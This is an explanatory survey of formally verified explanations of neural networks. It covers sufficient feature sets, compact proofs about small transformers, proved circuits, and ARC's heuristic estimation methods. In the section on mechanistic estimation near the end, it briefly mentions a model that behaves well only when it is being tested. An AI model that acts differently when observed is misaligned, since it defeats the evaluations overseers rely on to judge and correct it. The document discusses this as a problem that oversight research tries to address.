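| Inputs held at 1 | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
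|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b*, or *a* and *c* | 2 | Yes |
| *b* and *c* | 1 | Yes |
| *a* | 0 | Yes |
| *b*, or *c* | −1 | No |
| None | −3 | No |

The set {*b*, *c*} is *subset-minimal* because dropping either feature would break the guarantee. But {*a*} is also sufficient and has only one feature. It is *cardinally minimal*, meaning no sufficient set has fewer features.

Both explanations are correct, but they have no feature in common. Someone who sees only {*b*, *c*} might conclude that *a* doesn't matter, even though it has the largest weight. The proof establishes only that the listed features are enough on their own, but papers in this field often call the other features "irrelevant".

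### One verifier call per feature

The standard way to find a subset-minimal explanation is a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free the next feature and ask a verifier whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again and move on.

In the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the algorithm frees *a* but not *b* or *c*, and returns {*b*, *c*}. In the order *c*, *b*, *a*, it frees *c* and *b* and returns {*a*}. One pass is enough, because if the algorithm can't free a feature, it still can't after freeing more of the others. A 28-by-28-pixel image therefore takes 784 calls, one per pixel.

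Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass doesn't work, although it would be quicker. In the example, freeing any one of the three inputs is safe, but freeing *a* and *b* together can bring the score down to −1.

Finding the smallest explanation is much harder. Suppose a model has 20 features, any 11 of them are sufficient, and no 10 are. To prove that 11 is the minimum, a search that relies only on the verifier's answers has to rule out all 184,756 sets of 10, because ruling out one gives no information about the others. The greedy algorithm needs only 20 calls to the verifier. The number of calls needed to find the smallest explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each call is an NP-hard problem. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as infeasible for standard networks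 even on toy examples.

### Faster searches on image classifiers

Methods for image classifiers therefore aim for subset-minimal explanations, and recent work has mostly tried to find them faster. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. It uses linear bounds on the network to calculate how much each pixel could reduce the predicted label's lead over a rival. A batch of pixels is safe to free if these reductions add up to no more than the lead. In the three-input example, the lead is 4 and the reductions for *a*, *b* and *c* are 3, 2 and 2, so *b* and *c* can be freed together but *a* and *b* can't.

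With several rival labels, the predicted label has a separate lead over each, and finding the largest safe batch is NP-hard, so FAME adds pixels to the batch one at a time, starting with those that would reduce the leads least. The bounds are also too loose to be useful if every pixel can vary, so FAME limits how many can vary at once and recalculates the bounds after each batch.

The comparison was with VeriX+, an earlier method that speeds up the greedy algorithm by testing pixels in batches. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

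| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

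FAME was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were larger on one of the traffic-sign networks, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. FAME's own sets are provably sufficient, but they may contain pixels that a more exact verifier could remove. The last column shows the results after removing these pixels, which takes up most of the time FAME saved on the convolutional networks.

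*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) keeps the exact verifier but avoids repeating its work. Successive calls to the verifier differ by only one or a few pixels, so the paper's program, FaVeX, can reuse the verifier's splits of the previous problem. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the failed attempt that has come closest so far. FaVeX didn't reuse earlier splits on the smallest network. There, testing pixels in batches, as VeriX+ does, cut the time from 183 seconds with the plain greedy algorithm to 65. The faster search for counterexamples cut it to 26, and returning to one pixel at a time once the batches stopped succeeding cut it to 21. The average explanation size stayed the same.

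| Network for handwritten digits | Each pixel may change by | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 20 ReLUs | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| Fully connected, 100 ReLUs | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

The last row is an average over only three images. The network in that row has about 230,000 ReLUs, and the verifier often reached its limit of 60 seconds per call. The usual approach keeps a pixel in the explanation if the verifier times out on it. On this network, it took four hours per image and produced sets of 452 pixels, all kept because of timeouts.

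De Palma and colleagues let these undecided pixels vary in later calls instead, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels, 249 remained undecided, and for each of 207 others the program found an altered image with a different label. The researchers regard these 207 as the most informative pixels, and in one example they showed a recognisable change from one digit to another. But the counterexamples may also depend on changes to the undecided pixels. In the paper's nine-feature example, one feature is safe to free under the usual approach but is classed as decisive under the new one.

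### Wider ranges need longer lists

The three-input score shows why explanations get longer as the guarantee covers more. Suppose the inputs can take values other than 0 and 1, and each can move by up to *r* from its current value of 1. Freeing *a* can then lower the score by up to 3*r*, and freeing either *b* or *c* can lower it by up to 2*r*. The total drop must not exceed 4.

| Range *r* | A smallest explanation | Number of features |
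|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.57 | Nothing | 0 |
| Above 0.57, up to 1 | *a* | 1 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | *a* and *b* | 2 |
| Above 2 | *a*, *b* and *c* | 3 |

For any model and input, a set of features that is sufficient for a wide range of changes is also sufficient for every narrower range inside it, so the smallest sufficient set can never shrink as the range widens. The two goals therefore conflict, because a guarantee that covers more changes may need more features than a person can take in. A better algorithm can't remove this conflict, since at best it finds the smallest set.

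A different model can have smaller explanations even when the range is wider. On traffic signs, FaVeX's explanations averaged 352 pixels for a network with 20 ReLUs and a range of 0.05, but 287 pixels for a network with 100 ReLUs and a range twice as wide. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the second network was more robust. The four networks trained on digits also differ from one another, so the sizes of their explanations don't measure the effect of the range alone.

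The explanation in the first row of the table is empty because the answer can't change within that range, so no feature needs to be fixed. An empty explanation is the best possible result for someone who wants a guarantee, but it gives no reasons for the answer. Boumazouza and colleagues averaged the sizes of their explanations only over images for which the network was not robust, where some pixels had to be fixed.

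### A proof about one particular mistake

A method can produce a shorter list by proving less. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user choose which wrong label to guard against.

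The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that label's score. It then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of the list that can all vary within the range without the wrong label's score reaching the right label's score. Letting more pixels vary can only make the mistake easier, so the program can use binary search, which takes about ten calls for 784 pixels.

The highlighted pixels in the resulting set may change while the rest stay fixed, which is the reverse of a sufficient explanation. On a small digit network, the set contained 121 pixels on average and took 12 seconds to compute. On a traffic-sign network, it contained 31 and took 47 seconds. VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, produced sets of 472 and 765 pixels on the same networks and took 12 and 26 minutes. The computing times can be fairly compared, but the set sizes can't because the two kinds of set mean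 different things.

These sets also shrink as the range widens. For a convolutional digit network, the average fell from 476 pixels to 238 when the range increased from about 0.10 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues treat a smaller set as a more focused explanation, but it is a weaker guarantee because fewer pixels can safely change. An empty set means the program couldn't guarantee safety even for the top-ranked pixel. The verification method for this network comes from work on probabilistic robustness analysis, so these results are likely high-probability guarantees rather than strict proofs.

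A targeted guarantee also doesn't rule out the other wrong labels. The stop sign might be guaranteed not to be classified as a 60 km/h limit but still be classified as "no passing". This is reasonable if the user has correctly ranked how dangerous each misclassification is.

### Whether a set of pixels explains anything

An explanation with 457 of an image's 784 pixels covers more than half of the image. De Palma and colleagues call one such set "too large to be meaningful". FAME's best result, 114 pixels, covers about 15% of the image, but that is still far too many pixels to consider one by one.

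Even a small set of pixels can be hard to interpret, because people don't reason in single pixels. A reader has to look for a shape in the set, such as the open top of a 4. The proof establishes only that these exact pixel values keep the label the same, not that the network responds to an open top.

The set of pixels in the explanation also depends on the order in which the program tries to free them. On one traffic-sign network, with the same range and verifier, VeriX's order gave an average of 852 pixels, while one of FaVeX's orders gave 287. Both sets came with a proof of sufficiency, but a reader shown the larger one would think the network needed much more of the sign than a reader shown the smaller one.

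The experiments in these papers measure size, time and properties of the network's output. They don't test whether people understand a model better with a proved explanation, and Wang and colleagues say that studies with domain experts are still needed. A simple test would be to show people an explanation and several altered images, and ask which images would keep their label. A sufficient explanation should help more than a relevance map, because it gives a definite answer for any image that changes only the free pixels within the range. But people would first have to tell whether any of several hundred fixed pixels had changed.

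The prospects are better for tables of data, where a feature may be a person's age or number of late payments. A list of four or five such features is easy to read, and a person can check whether they have changed.

### The smallest explanation of an additive model

Bassan and colleagues found that even the smallest explanation is practical to compute for *neural additive models*. These are additive models, like the one for pneumonia, in which a small neural network computes each feature's curve.

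If the answer is "yes" and each feature has its own range, freeing a feature can lower the model's total by at most the difference between its curve's current value and the curve's lowest value in that range. Because the model adds the curves' values together, this drop doesn't depend on the other features' values.

The best features to free are therefore those with the smallest drops, however many are freed. If an explanation fixes a feature with a small drop and frees one with a larger drop, swapping the two reduces the total possible fall in the score, so the new set, which is the same size, is still sufficient. In the three-input example, the drops are 3, 2 and 2, so sorting puts *b* and *c* first. Freeing both can lower the score by exactly the 4 points available and leaves {*a*}, whereas the greedy algorithm found {*a*} only if it started with *b* or *c*.

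The same sorting already worked for linear scores with inputs of 0 and 1. Curves are harder, because a program first has to find how low each one goes. The algorithm has two stages:

1. For each curve, the verifier answers questions such as "does this curve ever fall below −0.5 in the range?" Each answer halves the interval that contains the lowest value. The program stops when the intervals are narrow enough to put the drops in order.
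2. The program uses binary search to find how many features it can free in that order, with one call on the whole model for each attempt.

With 30 features, the second stage takes about five calls, compared with 30 for the greedy algorithm and up to 2³⁰, about a billion, for an exhaustive search. The first stage needs more calls, but each involves only a small network with a single input. For example, locating the lowest value to within 1/128 on a curve that spans 8 units takes ten halvings. For 30 features, this takes 300 small calls, or ten rounds if a separate processor handles each feature. The total therefore grows logarithmically with the number of features only if there are enough processors.

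Drops that are almost equal take the longest to separate, but Bassan and colleagues prove that for ReLU models, the number of steps is at most proportional to the size of the model's description.

They compared the algorithm with the greedy one on three datasets, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier for both. The greedy algorithm took the features either in their listed order or in an order based on how sensitive the model was to each.

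| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On HELOC, FICO's dataset on home-equity credit lines, the new algorithm's explanations were much shorter than the greedy ones but took longer to compute, an exception to the paper's general claim of greater speed. On the credit data, the greedy algorithm with a good order matched the new one almost exactly in explanation size, but it did not prove that no shorter explanation existed.

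For monotone networks, by contrast, earlier work cited by Bassan and colleagues shows that sufficiency is easy to check, because the worst case occurs when every free feature takes its least favourable value. But finding the smallest sufficient set remains hard, because a feature's effect can depend on the others.

### Misreading the credit curves

An additive model's curves describe exactly how it works, but users may still need a separate explanation. Bassan and colleagues give an example from the HELOC model. A user who looks at the plotted curves for one applicant could conclude that feature 1 alone ensures a positive output, even though small changes to feature 15 or feature 18 can reverse the classification.

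For example, suppose feature 1 contributes +2, feature 15 contributes +0.4 and everything else contributes −0.8, for a score of 1.6. Feature 1 makes by far the largest contribution. But if feature 15's curve drops steeply just beside the applicant's value, a small change in that value could lower its contribution to −1.5. The score would then be −0.3, even though feature 1 hadn't changed.

The curves were accurate, and a careful reader could have found the drop by locating the lowest point on every curve within the range around the applicant and adding up the drops. This is tedious by eye but easy for a program. The proof is useful here because it covers combinations of changes, which a person reading one point on each graph is likely to misjudge.

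A drop can also be completely missing from a plot, because software usually draws a curve by computing its value at selected points, and a narrow drop can fall between two of them.

A proved explanation wouldn't replace reading the graphs, however. It might show that a history of asthma and a normal temperature are sufficient for the pneumonia model to predict low risk. This would be correct about the model, but a doctor would still have to recognise that it was medically absurd.

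### Sampling instead of proving

Sampling is a much faster way to look for sufficient features. Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On HELOC, this cut the time from 318 seconds to 7 and the average explanation size from 5.6 features to 3.0. On the credit data, the time fell from 133 seconds to 5 and the average size from 3.8 features to 2.7. But when they checked the sampled explanations with the verifier, only 25% on HELOC and 31% on the credit data were sufficient.

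The sampled explanations are shorter partly because they are wrong. The lowest value in a sample can't be below the true minimum and is often above it, so sampling tends to underestimate how far the score can fall. The program then frees features that it should have kept.

*Anchors*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, also uses samples, but it aims only to find features that keep the prediction the same with high probability. Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version, which needed 42 pixels and 4 seconds for a digit, and 75 pixels and 9 seconds for a traffic sign. VeriX needed several hundred pixels and many minutes on the same networks.

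They also replaced the pixels outside each explanation with pixels from images of a chosen wrong class, and measured how often the label avoided changing to that class. With the adapted Anchors, it did so in 94% of trials on digits but only 56% on traffic signs, compared with 99% and 93% with VeriX. VeriX's explanations could still fail this test because its proofs cover only small changes to the pixels, and the replacements could be larger.

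An explanation can reasonably leave features out when the model's answer is very likely to stay the same without fixing them. Suppose a model answers "yes" unless ten binary inputs are all 0, and all ten are currently 1. If the inputs vary at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the answer is "yes" in 1,023 of 1,024 cases. A method that requires a 95% probability of the same answer could correctly report that no feature needs to be fixed. A proved explanation has to include one of the ten, and any one will do, to rule out the case where all ten are 0. The shorter explanation is probably more useful if the inputs change by accident, but not if someone is choosing them to change the decision, because that person will set all ten to 0.

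## How understanding small transformers shortens proofs about them

A verifier that checks a sufficient explanation has every weight of the network but no account of what the network has learned. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to provide one by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to shorten proofs that guarantee the performance of small networks.

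### A network that picks the largest number

A *transformer* is the type of network behind today's large language models. It reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are usually pieces of words but here are whole numbers from 0 to 63. An *attention head* gives the tokens weights that add up to 1 and mixes information from them in those proportions. The network then scores every possible answer and outputs the one that scores highest.

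Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers and output the largest. Each network had a single layer with one attention head and no ReLU units. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The researchers worked out by hand how one of these networks works, then measured the others to confirm that they work the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.44.

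For the input 12, 30, 40, 41, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 41, 23% on 40, and almost none on 12 and 30. The network copies them in those proportions, so 41 gets the highest score. The input 40, 40, 40, 41 is harder because the three 40s together receive 47% of the attention and 41 receives 53%, so a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

The rest of the network has little effect. When the researchers stopped a number's position from influencing attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

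### Shorter proofs of accuracy

The goal is to prove that a network gives the correct output on at least a stated fraction of all inputs. This guarantee concerns the whole set of inputs, whereas a robustness certificate covers the inputs near a single input.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, when run on any network of this design, computes a number no higher than that network's accuracy. The second is a record of the program running on one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 networks.

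The longest proof runs the network on every possible input. It requires no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the cases by 64.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head only takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 30, 41, 25. The program checks simpler inputs that keep 41 as the largest number and 25 in last place but have only one other value, such as 12, 12, 41, 25 and 30, 30, 41, 25. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. Roughly, a mixture of wrong numbers can't distort the average more than the worst of them could alone. Each simpler input has at most three different values, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The program also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which weakens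 the result only slightly because order has little effect on these networks' output.

The shortest proofs don't go through every combination of three values. They rely on more of the account, including the finding that numbers well below the maximum get almost no attention. A number 5 below the maximum gets about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum. The program can therefore treat all such numbers as one group and assume the worst about what the network copies from them.

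| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check combinations of three values | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check combinations of two values | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error in attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

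The percentages are averages over the 151 networks. They are lower limits, so a proof of 70.2% is correct but substantially understates the networks' accuracy. The second proof is the most impressive, because it is about four million times shorter than the first and its limit is less than five percentage points lower.

### What the understanding contributes

The last column in the table gives the *unexplained dimensionality*, the researchers' measure of how much an account leaves out. It is the number of quantities someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the account is right. Without any account, they would need 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about 1.1 billion numbers. Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter.

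They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Most of the reduction in length comes from the first two steps in the table. The proofs in the last three rows are about equally long, although their unexplained dimensions differ by a factor of two.

The researchers could not shorten every part of the proofs. They found no way to put limits on the copying step with less computation than multiplying out its matrices in full. They knew that the network copies numbers, but not how it copies 64 different numbers through an internal list of only 32 values. They also learned about the network from some of the proofs. For example, they could replace one part of the network's response to the last number with its average without weakening the proof much, which showed that this part hardly depends on the last number.

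Their second finding concerns faithfulness. In their explanation, attention depends only on how large a number is. If this were exactly true, the 64-by-64 table of attention scores would have 64 identical rows. In the trained networks, the pattern of identical rows was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, but the ratio varied between networks.

Gross and colleagues applied the same proofs to all the networks and found that those with a higher ratio got tighter bounds. For the strategy with the clearest trend, each increase of 100 in the ratio raised the proved share of the true accuracy by about two percentage points. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. The proof's length hardly changes between networks, so this is better evidence about faithfulness than comparing different proofs would be.

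### Small errors that add up

Each simplification introduces an error, and the proof has to allow for the worst way in which the errors could combine. Knowing more about how quantities vary can reduce the loss. Suppose that the network's margin (the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival) is the sum of two parts. The first depends on *y*, and the second depends on *y* and slightly on *z*:

| | First part | Second part | Sum |
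|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 1 | 10 | −9.5 to −8.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| *y* = 2 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The margin is always at least 0.5, so the network is always right. But a program that minimises the two parts separately gets a lower bound of 0 + (−9.5) = −9.5, which is too low to prove this. The bound combines the first part at *y* = 2 with the second at *y* = 1, and *y* can't have both values at once.

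To fix this, the researchers move the second part's average for each *y* (−9 and 1) into the first part. The first part then equals 1 in both rows, and the second part varies only between −0.5 and 0.5. Minimising the two parts separately now gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the true minimum. In the proof that checks combinations of two values, this trick raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, and the proof stayed about the same length.

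The trick works because the second part has a known pattern. Gross and colleagues identify errors without any pattern as the main obstacle. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and simplifying each one introduces a small error. When the researchers assumed that the four errors combine in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which was too large for the proof to be useful.

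For example, suppose a layer has 100 inputs, each with an error of 0.01, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If all the errors shift the output in the same direction, the output error is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. If their directions are random, most of them cancel and the typical output error is √100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01. After four such layers, the worst-case error is 100, while the typical error is still 0.01.

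A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors cancel. In a trained network, there may be no short explanation for why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common, which would make the problem worse for deeper networks. They studied one-layer networks trained on a toy task, and they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Circuits with a proof of agreement

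Larger networks are too complicated to reverse-engineer in full, so researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that they claim accounts for one of its behaviours. To test the claim, they usually *patch* the rest of the network by fixing its activations (the values its units output) at zero or at their averages. They then check on a sample of inputs whether the network's output stays nearly the same.

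Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to prove this agreement across a whole region of inputs. Take a network with two ReLU units:

output = max(0, *x*) + 5 · max(0, *x* − 2)

If the proposed circuit is the first unit alone, it agrees with the network at *x* = 0.5, 1 and 1.8. But at *x* = 2.1, the network outputs 2.6 and the circuit outputs 2.1. A proof that the two agree for all *x* between 0 and 2.1 would fail unless the researchers accepted a difference of 0.5.

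Verifiers normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into one. They give both the same input and fix the missing parts of the copy at constant values. The verifier then looks for an input in the region that makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If no such input exists, the circuit is faithful throughout the region.

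A circuit may still depend on the constants used for patching. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, since a unit might never output zero in normal use. A second kind of proof therefore lets the rest of the network take any values it could produce on some input in a region. The verifier gives one input to the circuit and another to the full network, and copies the missing values from the full network into the circuit.

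The experiments compared proved circuits with circuits that the same search found by testing samples. The circuits' components were single units for handwritten digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets.

| Images | Circuit found by sampling: size | Share faithful throughout the region | Proved circuit: size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
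| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sampling took less than a second for each circuit, but most of the circuits it found disagreed with the network somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were faithful by construction and only slightly larger. For patching, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages remained faithful when the patched values could vary, and the proved circuits were about the same size.

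All these experiments used small image models from verification research, not language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks. Gross and colleagues also had an account of what their model's parts do, which a proved circuit doesn't provide. The proof shows that 16 units are enough to reproduce the network's scores for a digit, but a person still has to work out how they do it.

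### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to study, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with an example based on XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Anything combined with itself by XOR gives 0, so pairs cancel. The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components:

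*v*₁ = *x*₂  *v*₂ = *x*₁  *v*₃ = *x*₁  *v*₄ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂  *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂  *v*₆ = 0

It combines all six by XOR. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅, so the output is always *x*₂. A circuit is faithful if its components also combine to give *x*₂.

| Type | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
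| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | *v*₁ |

The second example shows that testing components one at a time can mislead. Removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone breaks the circuit, so both seem essential, but removing both leaves *v*₁, which works perfectly. A researcher might reasonably conclude from the single-component tests that the network needs *x*₁ to compute its answer.

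Adding a component can break a circuit, as adding *v*₂ to *v*₁ does, whereas fixing an extra input feature never breaks the guarantee of a sufficient set. When used to find circuits, the greedy search that finds subset-minimal sets of features may therefore stop at a worse circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the search also works for circuits that must pass both kinds of proof, under certain conditions on the regions and on how the values of different components can combine. This is because a circuit that works whatever the other components do within their permitted range will still work when one of them runs normally.

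Finding the smallest circuit requires another idea, the *blocking set*, which is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. If *p* and *q* form one blocking set and *q* and *r* another, every faithful circuit needs at least one member of each, and *q* alone could satisfy both. The size of the smallest selection that includes a member of every known blocking set is a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. If a verifier also proves that this selection is faithful, it is the smallest circuit. In some of the experiments, the greedy search had already found a circuit of this minimum size.

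### Whether proof length measures understanding

Gross and colleagues propose using proofs to grade interpretations of a network. A better interpretation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound, or both. This would give researchers, who can easily persuade themselves that an interpretation is right, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Neither the length of a proof nor the tightness of its bound is enough by itself to measure understanding. Proving that a network is at least 0% accurate takes no work, and running every input gives a perfect bound without any insight. Even a short proof with a tight bound may not reflect what people understand. The researchers had the same account of how the network works before and after they applied their trick with averages, but the accuracy they could prove doubled, so the bound depends partly on how clever the mathematics is.

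A correct account can also produce a loose bound. The networks do attend to large numbers and copy them, yet one of the proofs based on this account certifies only 31.6% accuracy for networks that are almost always right. The shortfall comes mainly from small errors that the proof can't show to be harmless. A loose bound may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right proof, although a tight bound is good evidence that an account is faithful.

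A proof's length in operations also has little to do with its readability. A record of two million additions and multiplications is short for a computer, but no person would read it. Mathematicians can read the accompanying argument, but the experiments don't test whether studying these proofs makes people better at predicting what a network will do. That would be the relevant test under the definition of interpretability in terms of human understanding.

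### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every accidental interaction between parts of a network, and that proving something has no structure is notoriously hard. For example, nearly everyone expects a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

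ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, a best guess based on treating quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For π, the guess is 1/10. In the earlier calculation with four layers, the estimate would use the typical error of 0.01 instead of the worst case of 100. If someone later finds a connection between the errors, the estimate has to change.

ARC tested the approach on the transformers that pick the largest number. Its explanation roughly followed the proof that checks combinations of three values, but approximated the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved bounds. This is encouraging, but unlike a proved bound, an estimate can be too high.

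ARC also has a measure of understanding called *surprise accounting*. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the outcome of a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The measure adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation. These correspond respectively to a proof's length and tightness, but they can be added because both are in bits.

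ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. The circuit has two halves joined by a final OR gate. A person who examines it might notice the following patterns one after another:

| Pattern | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, which is true for 3/4 of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
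| The NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last pattern means the two halves always output opposite values, so one of them is always true. The third row shows that a real discovery may barely improve the total until another discovery makes it useful. ARC built one half from 21 random choices, made the other half its opposite, and joined the two with an OR, so an explanation probably has no further structure to use.

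The measure doesn't require an explanation to be simple. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a table of those facts may be the best explanation. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a faithful account of a messy network, but some explanations with the best possible total will still be too long for anyone to read.

### Estimates that don't run the network

*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted in 2025. People normally estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that, for any network, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can do at least as well in the same time. In some cases it should do far better. For example, if a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating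 the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes a few million samples, while observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸.

The algorithm has to be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC admits it can't define formally. The main rule is that the algorithm can't assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 binary inputs and outputs 1 on each of 100 random trials. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm whose explanation predicts an average of 0 would adjust that prediction only for the 100 tested inputs, out of 1,048,576, and estimate about 0.0001. Even if the network always outputs 1, the algorithm needs an explanation of why before it can estimate 1.

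This caution helps with a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. But it makes the result depend heavily on the explanation, and a poor explanation can produce a much worse estimate than ordinary sampling.

The latest results concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. For a single ReLU unit whose weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Deriving this takes one line of mathematics, while an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. For later layers, the method tracks each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together and, with more computation, relationships among three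 or four units.

On networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of sampling with about 1,000 times less computation for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, sufficiently wide networks and sufficiently small errors, their method beats sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

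The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost certainly contain no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in running time the method was often slower than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised the software.

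A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the result doesn't yet show that the approach can explain a trained model. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Training can make complicated relationships among many units important, and the method would leave these out unless an explanation identified them. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, as the relationships form. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher calls this part of the plan half-baked and says the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example.

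Success wouldn't necessarily make networks interpretable. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the conjecture could formally define mechanistic interpretability, but ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so only an algorithm could use it. The result would be closer to functional transparency, although an estimate gives weaker assurance than a proof because it depends on nobody having missed any structure.

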